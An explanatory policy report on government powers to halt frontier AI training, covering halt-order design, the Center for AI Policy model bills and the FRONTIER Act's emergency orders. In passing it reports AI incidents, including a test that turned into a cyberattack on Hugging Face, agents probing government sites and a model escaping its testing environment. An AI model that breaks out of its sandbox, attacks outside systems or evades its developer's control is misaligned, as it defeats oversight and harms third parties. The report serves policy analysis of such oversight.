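# Government emergency powers to halt AI training: design, frequency of use and effects on safety

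## What a halt order would stop

A halt order is a government order that legally requires an AI developer to stop or restrict work on a model because of an urgent danger. It may apply to the model's training, the developer's internal use of it, or its deployment to people outside the company. Proposals for such orders mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build. Bills often define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it.

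A halt order could stop a training run, stop a company from using its own model, or switch off a system that the public already relies on. These are separate acts, and an order for one can leave the other two unaffected, but public debate tends to group them under names like "pause" and "kill switch". Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

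The demand for a government halt goes back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that they wanted the pause to be verifiable but did not say how to verify it, and that they wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies refused. Mila, the Quebec institute whose founder signed the letter, stresses in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that they were asking only for a step back from a dangerous race, not an end to AI development. *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, puts the number of signatories at more than 30,000.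 The laboratories did not pause, and Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to and that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from stopping.

### From training run to public release

A frontier model begins with the main training run, often called pre-training. Thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and other data for weeks or months. The model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the training program repeatedly adjusts so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in the data. Most of the model's general knowledge comes from this run.

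In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts each of a set of tasks many times, developers score the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of the tasks involve running code or using other software, so a model at this stage may already be acting on real computers. The developer also tests what the model can do (breaking into computer systems, for example) and how it behaves. Staff may start using it in their own work, often as an agent that carries out long programming jobs. Finally, the developer releases the model through a chat product, through a paid interface (API) for other companies' software, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. These stages overlap, since developers test unfinished versions and internal use can begin long before release.

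An order against the main training run would stop the developer from producing a more capable model. It would also have to rest on the least evidence, because nobody knows exactly what a half-trained model will be able to do when it is finished. Existing models would stay in use, and competitors outside the order could continue training.

One real example of a stop at the RL stage is a voluntary pause at OpenAI. In July 2026, a safety test at the company turned into an actual cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. The company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while staff did smaller training runs and looked for evidence that the models behaved as intended. Sam Altman,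 OpenAI's chief executive, said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A stop in training affects releases only after a delay, because models already past that stage can still be released.

The Hugging Face attack shows that a test can itself do harm. OpenAI responded by pausing work in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. But tests are also how a developer or a government finds out whether a suspected danger is real, so an order that stopped all of them would stop the work most likely to justify lifting the order. OpenAI dealt with this problem by moving safety and alignment research (alignment is the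 effort to make AI systems behave as intended) into its newly secured environments ahead of other work.

Internal use of a model can call for a halt well before the company is ready to release it. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. This follows the reasoning in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, which requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" threshold. A model at "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whatever the company plans to do with it. A government order against internal use would keep the model from acting inside the company's systems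 and from helping to build its successor, but the weights would remain on the company's servers, where a thief could still copy them.

An order to stop deployment protects the public from misuse of the model and from its faults, and outsiders can easily see whether the company has complied. The company can still train, test and use the model internally. If the company has already published the weights, the order comes too late because other people have copies.

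OpenAI's second pause, in September, shows that training can stop while public services continue. After a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its newest models and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the public API ran as usual, as the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

### Checkpoints

Interrupting a training run does not normally destroy the work. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's weights, the running figures the training method needs to continue, and a record of how far the run has got through its data. Developers save checkpoints because something often breaks when a run uses thousands of chips, and one fault could otherwise wipe out weeks of computing. When the halt ends, engineers can resume from the latest checkpoint, losing only the work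 done since it was saved. The halt also delays the run, and the developer loses whatever the idle chips and staff could have done in the meantime.

A company that obeys an order to stop training still has its saved checkpoints, which are working models. It can test them, use them internally or even release them unless the order forbids those things too. An order meant to freeze a dangerous model therefore has to cover the saved copies as well as the training run.

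Resuming a halted run also brings back whatever was wrong with the model. Engineers can fix problems in the surrounding security while the checkpoint is in storage, but if the problem is in what the model learned, they may have to return to an earlier checkpoint or start over. In September OpenAI decided to restart the run involved in the incident from scratch, with more alignment measures, 北京商报 reported. It resumed its other frontier work, both RL training and internal use, on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the pause, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

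### Orders, licences, pauses and bans

Under a licensing system, a developer must show that its work is safe enough before it gets permission to start. Under a halt power, it can start without permission, and the burden of proof is on the government to justify stopping it. A statute can contain both, with licences for ordinary times and halt orders for emergencies.

In a voluntary pause, the company alone decides when to stop, what counts as fixed and when to start again. OpenAI said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). 刘 reported that after the August pause, commenters asked what evidence outsiders could check, and some suspected that "safety" might become a convenient explanation for training runs that had gone badly. A company that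 pauses alone also risks falling behind its competitors. Altman told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a pause with rival laboratories, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be hard to reach.

An order could bind several competitors at once and take the decision to resume away from them. It cannot easily make them use the time well. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paired its August pause with a shift of resources towards safety, but a halted company that didn't intend to do the same could simply wait.

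A ban has no expiry date and no conditions for lifting it. The moratorium that the 2023 signatories wanted falls somewhere between a ban and a halt order. It would have been temporary, but it would have applied to everyone above a set level of capability, without any finding about a particular model. Some bills combine these measures. One from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Klaassen and Frazier cite, would ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

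### The parts of a halt power

Whatever form it takes, a halt power has to settle seven matters:

- the trigger, meaning the facts or the official finding that the law requires before anyone may issue an order;
- the holder, the official, agency or court that issues it;
- the scope: one model, one company or a whole industry, and which of the stages from training to deployment;
- the duration, which may run to a fixed date, after which the order lapses unless the holder renews it, or may be open-ended;
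- review, meaning who can overturn the order, and how fast;
- the penalty for disobeying;
- the conditions for release, which tell the developer what it must fix or prove before it can resume.

On 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction (a court order to do something or to stop doing it) against OpenAI, which he had sued in June over what he called deceptive practices, negligence and a public nuisance. His motion cites the Hugging Face attack and other incidents (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). A judge of the state's 10th Judicial Circuit in Highlands County would hold the power to order the halt (News Service of Florida, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*). The order would apply only to OpenAI, and would cover both the building of new models and minors' access to ChatGPT. It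 would be lifted once independent guardrails were in place, according to Stan (2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request relies on general consumer protection and public nuisance law, so the court would have to decide whether a frontier training programme is dangerous without a statutory definition of danger.

A low trigger for a halt order is easier to defend if the order lapses within days and a court can review it at once, whereas an open-ended order against a whole industry needs much firmer grounds. Mike Litvinenko, a technology executive interviewed for TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, wanted a public body with technical skill, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. Ryoji Morii, another interviewee, warned that a few people in control of the power could abuse it for political or commercial ends, but that it would fail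 in an emergency if too many people had to agree.

### Two kinds of error

An authority with the power to halt AI training can err by ordering a halt when the feared danger is absent or by failing to order one when the danger is real. With evidence of a given quality, reducing one error increases the other, and how often the power is used depends on how the law balances the two.

Suppose, as an invented example, that officials receive 1,000 worrying reports, of which 20 point to a real danger. A loose trigger might catch 90% of the real dangers and misfire on 10% of the harmless reports, giving 18 justified halts, 2 misses and 98 false alarms. A strict trigger might catch only half the real dangers and misfire on 1% of the harmless reports, giving 10 justified halts, 10 misses and about 10 false alarms. The strict trigger cuts halts from 116 to about 20 but misses eight more real dangers.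 Because real dangers are rare in this example, even a fairly accurate trigger produces mostly false alarms. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires better evidence, for instance from testing or inspection.

OpenAI already makes this trade-off on a small scale. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to prove the flag is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI thus accepts many false alarms so that it misses few real breaches. That makes sense when a pause stops one activity for a few hours, but it is harder to defend when an order halts all of a company's training.

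Each false alarm gives developers a reason to contest the next order, and officials who have been wrong several times may hesitate when a halt is needed. But a power that has never been used may not work.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No government is publicly known to have ordered a developer to stop a training run. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, restricted foreign access to two finished models (Reuters, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced AI*, 2026). Florida's motion comes closest to a halt of training, but no ruling on it is publicly known. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act, which provides for emergency orders against individual models, would create a dedicated power.

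Half of US adults say AI development should pause, according to a September poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite. President Donald Trump told reporters the same month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported. So far, developers have halted work themselves, and OpenAI expects to do so again.

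## Power over the whole industry: the Center for AI Policy's model bills

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that would have let the US government halt the country's entire frontier AI industry. The group hoped that members of Congress would introduce all or part of the bill, called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. In the Center's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk, and that the government "must be prepared to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency". The first version, published that March, corresponded to one part of an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI, according to the Center's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024).

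The Center wanted to decide how the government would respond before an emergency came. It feared that officials without clear legal authority would either lose time working out what they could lawfully do, or overreact to a marginal threat by nationalising all advanced AI. It had in mind emergencies that unfold over days or weeks, because a slower one would leave time for ordinary legislation and a much faster one might be over before any government could respond.

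### Who could act, and for how long

The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The President would nominate its head, the Administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. In an emergency, the Administrator could act without waiting for the President. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute think tank, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the Administrator could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months "on his own authority".

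The President could go further by declaring an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, went through the bill section by section and reported that a declaration could last up to a year, after which only Congress could extend it. While it lasted, the government could:

- suspend permits that developers had already obtained;
- stop particular activities related to frontier AI;
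- require safety precautions;
- seize model weights;
- limit access to hardware;
- impose a general moratorium.

A catch-all clause would let the Administrator take any other action, consistent with the rest of the law, "that the Administrator deems necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk". The President would start the emergency, but the Administrator would decide much of what happened during it. Chilson added that the Administrator could destroy hardware and software as well as seize them, post guards to remove people from facilities, and call on the FBI and federal marshals.

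These measures would stop very different things. Limiting access to hardware would block new training runs, but a company that kept enough chips could still run the models it had already trained. Seizing weights would take away the checkpoints left by a stopped run, if the government got every copy. A moratorium would not require a finding that any particular company's model was dangerous, so it could stop a careful developer because of the risks another company took.

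In his *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024), Green-Lowe accused Chilson of inflating the time the Administrator could act alone to six months, and wrote that the powers "would lapse after 2 months without presidential approval". Neither man quoted the clause, and Mowshowitz's summary covers only the presidential stage, so the exchange does not settle how long the period was. Green-Lowe was responsible for writing the bill, which makes him the better source on its contents, though he was also defending it. Both figures could come from the same provision if the Administrator could act alone for two months and the President's approval extended that to six. In that case, Chilson gave the correct maximum but omitted the need for presidential approval after two months.

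The condition is important because it would make an elected official take responsibility for the halt within two months, and the halt would end if the President did nothing. But two months is a long time to stop an industry. It is about four times as long as OpenAI's August pause in RL training, and longer than some training runs take.

### What the emergency powers relied on

Suspending a permit stops only work that requires one. The bill sorted AI systems into tiers according to the danger they might pose. Initially, a system trained with fewer than 10^24 computing operations would fall into the lowest tier and face no restrictions. Above that level, a developer would have to register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of several listed benchmarks (standard tests of ability), it would count as "high-concern" and need permits, so the developer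 would have to report the score and stop training. This requirement would apply even without an emergency or an order to stop.

A high-concern system would have needed separate permits for its hardware, its training, possession of its weights and its deployment. Officials could therefore have stopped one stage without stopping the others. Suspending the permit for the weights would probably have restricted a company most, because a company with no right to possess a model could hardly keep using it internally.

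Ordinary permit decisions were slower. A panel of three randomly chosen officials had 60 days to rule on an application, and a developer could appeal a rejection to a board and then to the courts. The emergency section allowed intervention even against a developer that had already obtained a permit through this process.

Under the bill, anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take the steps in their power to comply would commit a felony, for which Mowshowitz gave a sentence of 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was only a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in jail. Mowshowitz guessed that the felony penalties were not too harsh, since prosecutors would have to prove that a defendant had knowingly broken the rules or openly defied them.

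The bill also set up a registry of high-performance AI chips. The Center argued that the government needed such records because it had no list of the country's data centres and would take months to find the chips and hire experts before it could enforce a halt. Chilson objected that anyone who bought, sold or even transported a single covered chip without the right form would commit a crime. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, argued that controlling specialised chips would be much less effective if developers learned to train frontier models on scattered ordinary computers. Mowshowitz expected such training to remain inefficient for some time.

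### Prior restraint, discretion and the courts

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning it would block expression in advance instead of punishing unlawful expression afterwards. Mowshowitz dismissed this because such critics object to every bill in the same terms, so their alarm is little evidence against this one. His complaint may be fair, but it doesn't answer the constitutional question, which also worries people who want strong controls. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that limits on releasing open models, or on offering access through an API, would amount to a prior restraint by an agency. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to shut down frontier development worldwide.

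The officials' broad discretion also drew criticism. Besides the catch-all clause, the bill directed courts to interpret the whole Act "broadly", to counter the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political weight. The agency would also be funded by its own fines and fees, which Chilson thought gave it a reason to impose them and weakened Congress's control of its budget. Robins, who liked the bill, thought one of its biggest failings was that it relied heavily on top officials embracing its spirit. His lesser criticism was that some of its checks on officials' power should be dropped, since he thought the bill could only work with well-intentioned officials anyway.

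The limits on court review that critics quoted applied to the agency's rules, not to challenges against emergency orders. If the agency had made a definition or a scoring criterion stricter, a court could not weaken or set aside the change without "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A company would find it very hard to prove that a risk was absent. This could have affected emergencies indirectly, because the definitions decided which developers the agency regulated. A reader commenting under *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a copy of Mowshowitz's article, described the section as a one-way ratchet in which the agency could tighten its rules almost at will but had to make formal findings before loosening them. The reader also counted at least 50 measures in the bill that no federal law had tried before,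 and thought that was far too many to try at once.

The bill would have reduced some of Congress's control over the rules. Major federal rules normally cannot take effect for 60 days, which gives Congress time to object. The Administrator could have waived this delay by finding that it would leave a major security risk uncontained, although Congress could still have struck the rule down later. When Congress strikes down a rule, the law ordinarily bars the agency from issuing substantially the same rule again, but the bill would have treated a rule as new if one important threshold or consequence differed by at least 20%. If Congress had rejected a threshold of 10^24 operations, for instance, the agency could have reissued the rule with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^24. Mowshowitz, who defended most of the bill, called this "shenanigans" and wanted the provision removed. He was less concerned about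 the 60-day exception because he understood that a company could still challenge the Administrator's finding in court.

Mowshowitz defended a clause on what courts should do if they found part of the Act unconstitutional. The clause required judges to amend that part so that it reduced major security risks as far as the Constitution allowed, instead of striking it out and leaving the Act ineffective. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, took this as a claim that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz thought it let courts carry out what Congress had intended, though he admitted he might have misunderstood how it would work.

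### Mowshowitz's case for an emergency power

Mowshowitz asked the bill's opponents whether a President who concluded that an AI system posed an imminent threat to human survival or national security should ask Congress to pass a law. He thought the government must be able to shut down a dangerous project, and that in practice it already could. He disliked states of emergency and accepted that a government with emergency powers may invent an emergency to use them. But he thought it worse for a government to take the same actions and call them something else, and he saw regular elections as the democratic check.

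This is a strong argument for having some lawful way to stop a dangerous project, but a much weaker one for this bill. The President in his example faces one system, and an order against that system would be enough. The example gives no reason to let an Administrator close the whole industry, or to let an emergency run for a year before Congress has to vote. Elections are also a slow check on a halt that lasts two months. A general moratorium is easier to justify when officials know that a danger exists but not which company's model is responsible, or when every leading model has the same flaw.

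Even a complete moratorium would have stopped only American developers. Another reader of *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* complained that the bill had no plan for diplomacy and that other countries would carry on. Someone else replied that many of them would follow the American example. A political professional whom Mowshowitz consulted was impressed with the drafting but thought it a serious mistake to create a new agency, which would take time to staff and organise, instead of using an existing one. This delay is especially a problem for an emergency power, because the emergency might come before the agency was ready.

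### The 2025 revision

In April 2025, the Center published a new version, the Responsible AI Act, which relied more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy in the hope of winning over Republicans. Independent auditors would have to confirm that a frontier system had adequate safeguards before its developer could get a deployment permit, according to *Center for AI Policy Unveils Model Legislation to Regulate Frontier AI Systems* (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A federal office would review the audits and could demand more protection.

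The later bill kept the emergency section. Its announced procedures included compensation for "innocent parties", which the Center had not mentioned when it announced the 2024 bill. The Center did not explain the addition, but it partly answers the objection that officials could seize a company's property over a danger that turned out not to exist. It would also make the government pay part of the cost of a false alarm, which would give officials a reason to check their evidence before acting. How much this would matter depends on who counts as innocent. A cloud provider clearly would if the government seized its chips because of a customer's model, but it is less clear whether a developer would if its own model looked dangerous and then proved harmless. The announcement left this definition and the time limits on emergency action to the bill itself.

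Other changes to the bill would also have affected the emergency powers. The new version exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. If that exemption extended to emergencies, the government could not have used the Act against a dangerous model from a developer below that threshold. The announcement also mentioned permits only for deployment. If training no longer needed a permit, officials could not have stopped a training run by suspending its permit and would have had to order it to stop directly. The Center now wanted chip reports only from wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter, a much lighter requirement than the registry Chilson had attacked.

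### What became of the bills

Neither bill became law. The 2024 version had no sponsor in Congress when Chilson wrote about it. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) called the revision "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress at the time, but also something like the minimum needed to protect humanity. The Center offered to help any office that wanted to take up just one part of the bill, with or without the Center's name on it.

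The Center's lobbyists found that congressional staff would discuss mandatory audits, but any mention of a ban or pause on superintelligence research tended to end the meeting quickly. By May 2025 the group had only enough money to last the month. One reader of the 2024 bill had argued that its value did not depend on its passing soon, because Congress would need to have a serious draft ready after a disaster.

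## One model at a time: the emergency orders of the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which contains a much narrower emergency power than the one the Center for AI Policy had proposed. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a particular developer's work on a particular frontier model. To halt the whole industry, the Secretary would have to issue a separate order to each developer and justify every one. The Secretary could not seize weights or chips, and no order could last more than 90 days without renewal.

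The lead sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) includes a statement from another sponsor, Erin Houchin, who pointed out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

### What an order could cover

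Before issuing a full order, the Secretary must find that the development, deployment or internal use of the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". An order could stop any one of these activities without stopping the others. It could also apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while certain safeguards were missing. For example, the Secretary could forbid a company from running a model as an agent on any computer with internet access, but let it keep testing the model on isolated machines. OpenAI set itself a similar limit after the Hugging Face attack.

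Section 8 does not expressly require the Secretary to choose the narrowest restriction that would work. But the rescission clause has a similar effect, because the Secretary must withdraw any part of an order that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk.

An order could still stop some safety testing. The bill's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it, so an order against deployment would not stop outside testing. But the bill does not define "development", and an order suspending development might stop the developer's own tests unless the Secretary exempted them.

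Section 8 also leaves a gap around stored models. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's storage of a model, but the Secretary can only suspend or restrict development, deployment and internal use. If spies might steal the weights of a model that nobody is using, Section 8 gives the Secretary no clear way to order better security.

Each order must name the developer and the model, describe the dangerous activity, set a timeline for compliance and state the criteria for lifting the restrictions. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must describe the fix. The Secretary can still issue an order when no fix is known.

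The Secretary must put the full finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons. A technical assessment is compulsory only if the Secretary has already published methods that bear on the question, and Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any. The department would therefore have more freedom if it published no methods. The Secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but can overrule that official.

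### The 72-hour referral

Most of the Act concerns transparency and audits. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess whether a developer's safety practices are adequate. A developer would have to hire one only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

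If a verification organization determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the organization reaches that conclusion, so it could spend weeks investigating a warning sign before the deadline applied. The Secretary must then consider an emergency order but does not have to issue one.

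The Secretary could also act without a referral, and against developers too small to need a verification organization. Developers themselves would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. These incidents include theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt.

The Act protects verification organizations from lawsuits over losses caused by a catastrophe, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. This immunity does not seem to cover a developer's losses from a halt that followed a mistaken referral, since no catastrophe would have happened. An organization might therefore face a greater risk of liability for a false alarm than for a missed danger, although it could lose its licence for failing to make a required referral.

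Referrals would also start late. Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire a licensed organization after the first suitable one got its licence. Section 8 has no such delay, so in an emergency soon after the law passed, the Secretary might have neither an outside auditor's opinion nor any published methods to apply.

### A halt from day 0

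The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the full finding. Normally the Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to fix the problem, though the bill sets no minimum time for this. If the danger leaves no time for these steps, the Secretary can skip them by explaining why in writing, but must promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem after serving the order.

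The halt proceeds as follows if the Secretary serves an order without notice, the developer waits until the last permitted day to ask for a hearing, and both sides use all the time they are allowed.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | The developer applies for an expedited hearing |
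| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision on the application |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order; ordinary court review becomes possible |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final order |
| 54 | If the developer sued on day 44, deadline for the court to set a schedule |
| 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |
| 224 | Latest end of a first renewal |

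The final order appears on day 44 because the Secretary can issue one only while a provisional order is in effect. If the developer has asked for a hearing and the Secretary has not decided by day 45, the provisional order lapses and the Secretary can no longer issue a final order. A new provisional order would require materially different facts and circumstances.

The developer could shorten the timetable by applying for a hearing sooner. A provisional order also lapses seven days after the decision on a hearing, so a developer that applied on day 1 would get a decision by day 31, and the order would end by day 38. A developer that fixed the problem in the first week could apply for rescission without waiting for the hearing, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

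At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define, supports the order and must give the developer the information behind it. The Secretary who halted the model, or a hearing officer the Secretary chooses, also decides whether the halt was justified. The bill requires a decision before a final order, but it does not require that decision to be in the government's favour. The wording therefore does not rule out a final order after the government has lost the hearing, though such an order would be hard to defend in court.

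The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, and the developer can challenge each renewal in court.

### Courts, Congress and penalties

A developer could not ask a court for ordinary review of a provisional order until a final order replaced it. If the Secretary halted a model for six weeks and then let the order lapse, a court might never rule on whether the evidence had been good enough. The developer would have lost those six weeks, and the Act, unlike the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill, offers no compensation.

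Constitutional claims are an exception. A developer could go to court on day 0 to claim that Section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It is less clear whether a developer could argue this early that the section is valid but a particular order violates its rights, such as its right to free speech, because the exception mentions the law and the Secretary's authority but not individual orders.

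Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can review a final order. The court must set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as it can, but it has no deadline for a decision. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn the order only if it is unlawful, "arbitrary, capricious" or an abuse of discretion, which is the usual test for federal agency decisions. The judge checks that the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasoned explanation, but does not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. The losing side can appeal.

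Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days and a report on the use of the power at least twice a year, but would not have to approve anything. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions where necessary, but would not have to publish provisional orders. Section 8 would not stop the developer from announcing a provisional order itself.

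Anyone who violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day of each violation, so one violation that continued for 45 days could bring a penalty of up to $450 million. A wilful violation would be a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Attorney General could also obtain an injunction against a company that was about to disobey, without having to prove that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

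### How much "imminent" restrains the Secretary

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will materially contribute to serious harm. The Secretary therefore has to find a present or impending risk of serious harm, but the harm itself need not be close.

This makes the trigger much looser than it sounds. A model that might help someone build a weapon in two years could pose a foreseeable and material risk today. That risk would be "imminent" under the definition because it is already present, even if nobody expected an attack soon. The bill sets no minimum probability and does not define "material".

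A court might read the words more strictly, because courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect, and the broader reading gives "imminent" almost none. The notice clause is weak evidence that "imminent" does mean something broader than "about to happen". It lets the Secretary skip notice when the imminence of the risk leaves no time for it, which implies that some imminent risks do leave time. A clearer definition could require that the harm be likely to occur before the government could finish an ordinary proceeding.

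The limits on the type and size of harm are firmer. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
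- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that produced defamation, put people out of work or caused many small frauds would not qualify. An escape from a test environment would have to be reported as a loss of control, but the Secretary could order a halt only by linking the escape to a possible disaster of the required size. That link might have been easy to make for OpenAI's Astra model, whose hacking ability had worried the company, because a major cyberattack can plausibly do $1 billion in damage.

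The Secretary's standard for acting would also be lower than the auditors'. A verification organization has to refer a model only if the model's safeguards fall short of an acceptable level, which the bill defines by weighing the model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. The Secretary's finding requires no such weighing, so the Secretary could in principle halt a model even if an auditor had just judged it acceptable because its benefits outweighed its dangers. An official might well want that power when a model benefits a company's customers but puts everyone else at risk, but the bill gives the developer no right to have the benefits considered.

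The same definition affects when an order ends. The Secretary must rescind an order when its stated criteria are met, or when lifting it would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. If almost any material risk counts as imminent, a developer would find the second test very hard to meet and would do better to press for precise criteria in the order itself.

### Orders on other grounds

Federal officials, including the President, could limit work on a frontier model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. An order that bypassed the section would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately in the Washington court. The sponsors evidently had a recent case in mind, or at least a very similar problem. In June the Commerce Department had used export-control powers against Anthropic's models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called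 that response heavy-handed and potentially legally questionable, and said the company received no due process.

Whether the clause applies depends on why the government acted. An official who wrote that a model must stay out of foreign hands, without mentioning catastrophe, could argue that Section 8 did not apply. The drafters partly anticipated this by covering actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a court could look beyond the stated purpose to officials' internal messages or public remarks. But the developer would need to obtain that evidence, and courts tend to defer to the government on national security.

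Here the loose trigger would help developers, because the more kinds of danger count as an imminent catastrophic risk, the more orders have to go through Section 8. A government that restricted a model because of its hacking ability could hardly claim that the order was unrelated to a foreseeable risk of a major cyberattack. It would have a better case if its reason was economic competition with China or a breach of a federal contract.

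An informal system would be harder to challenge. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto federal licensing system for AI models, based on a framework that the Trump administration had not released by mid-October. The exclusivity clause covers "conditioning" a developer's work as well as stopping it, so it could apply to licence conditions. But if the rules were secret, a company would struggle to prove why officials had set a condition, and it might not want to sue an agency whose goodwill it needed for its next release.

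The clause does not cover state governments. Section 9 would stop states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but it preserves generally applicable laws. Florida's request for an injunction against OpenAI relies on such laws, so it could probably go ahead even if the Act passed.

### Copies, successors and unfinished models

An order automatically covers any model made by modifying the halted model's weights, to prevent a developer from avoiding the order by changing the model slightly and renaming it. The bill's examples of modification include further training, merging the model with another, quantization (storing the weights less precisely so that the model takes less computing power to run) and pruning (removing some of the weights).

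An order also covers models that the developer later trains "in substantial part" on the halted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Developers often use one model to produce training data for the next, so an order against one model could stop much of a company's later work, possibly including safety research. The Secretary can exempt modified or derived models but has to do so in the order. The bill does not define "substantial part", so a company that used the halted model to write code for a new model, or to grade the new model's answers, might not know whether the order applied.

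These rules bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. An unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights would normally be free to keep using them.

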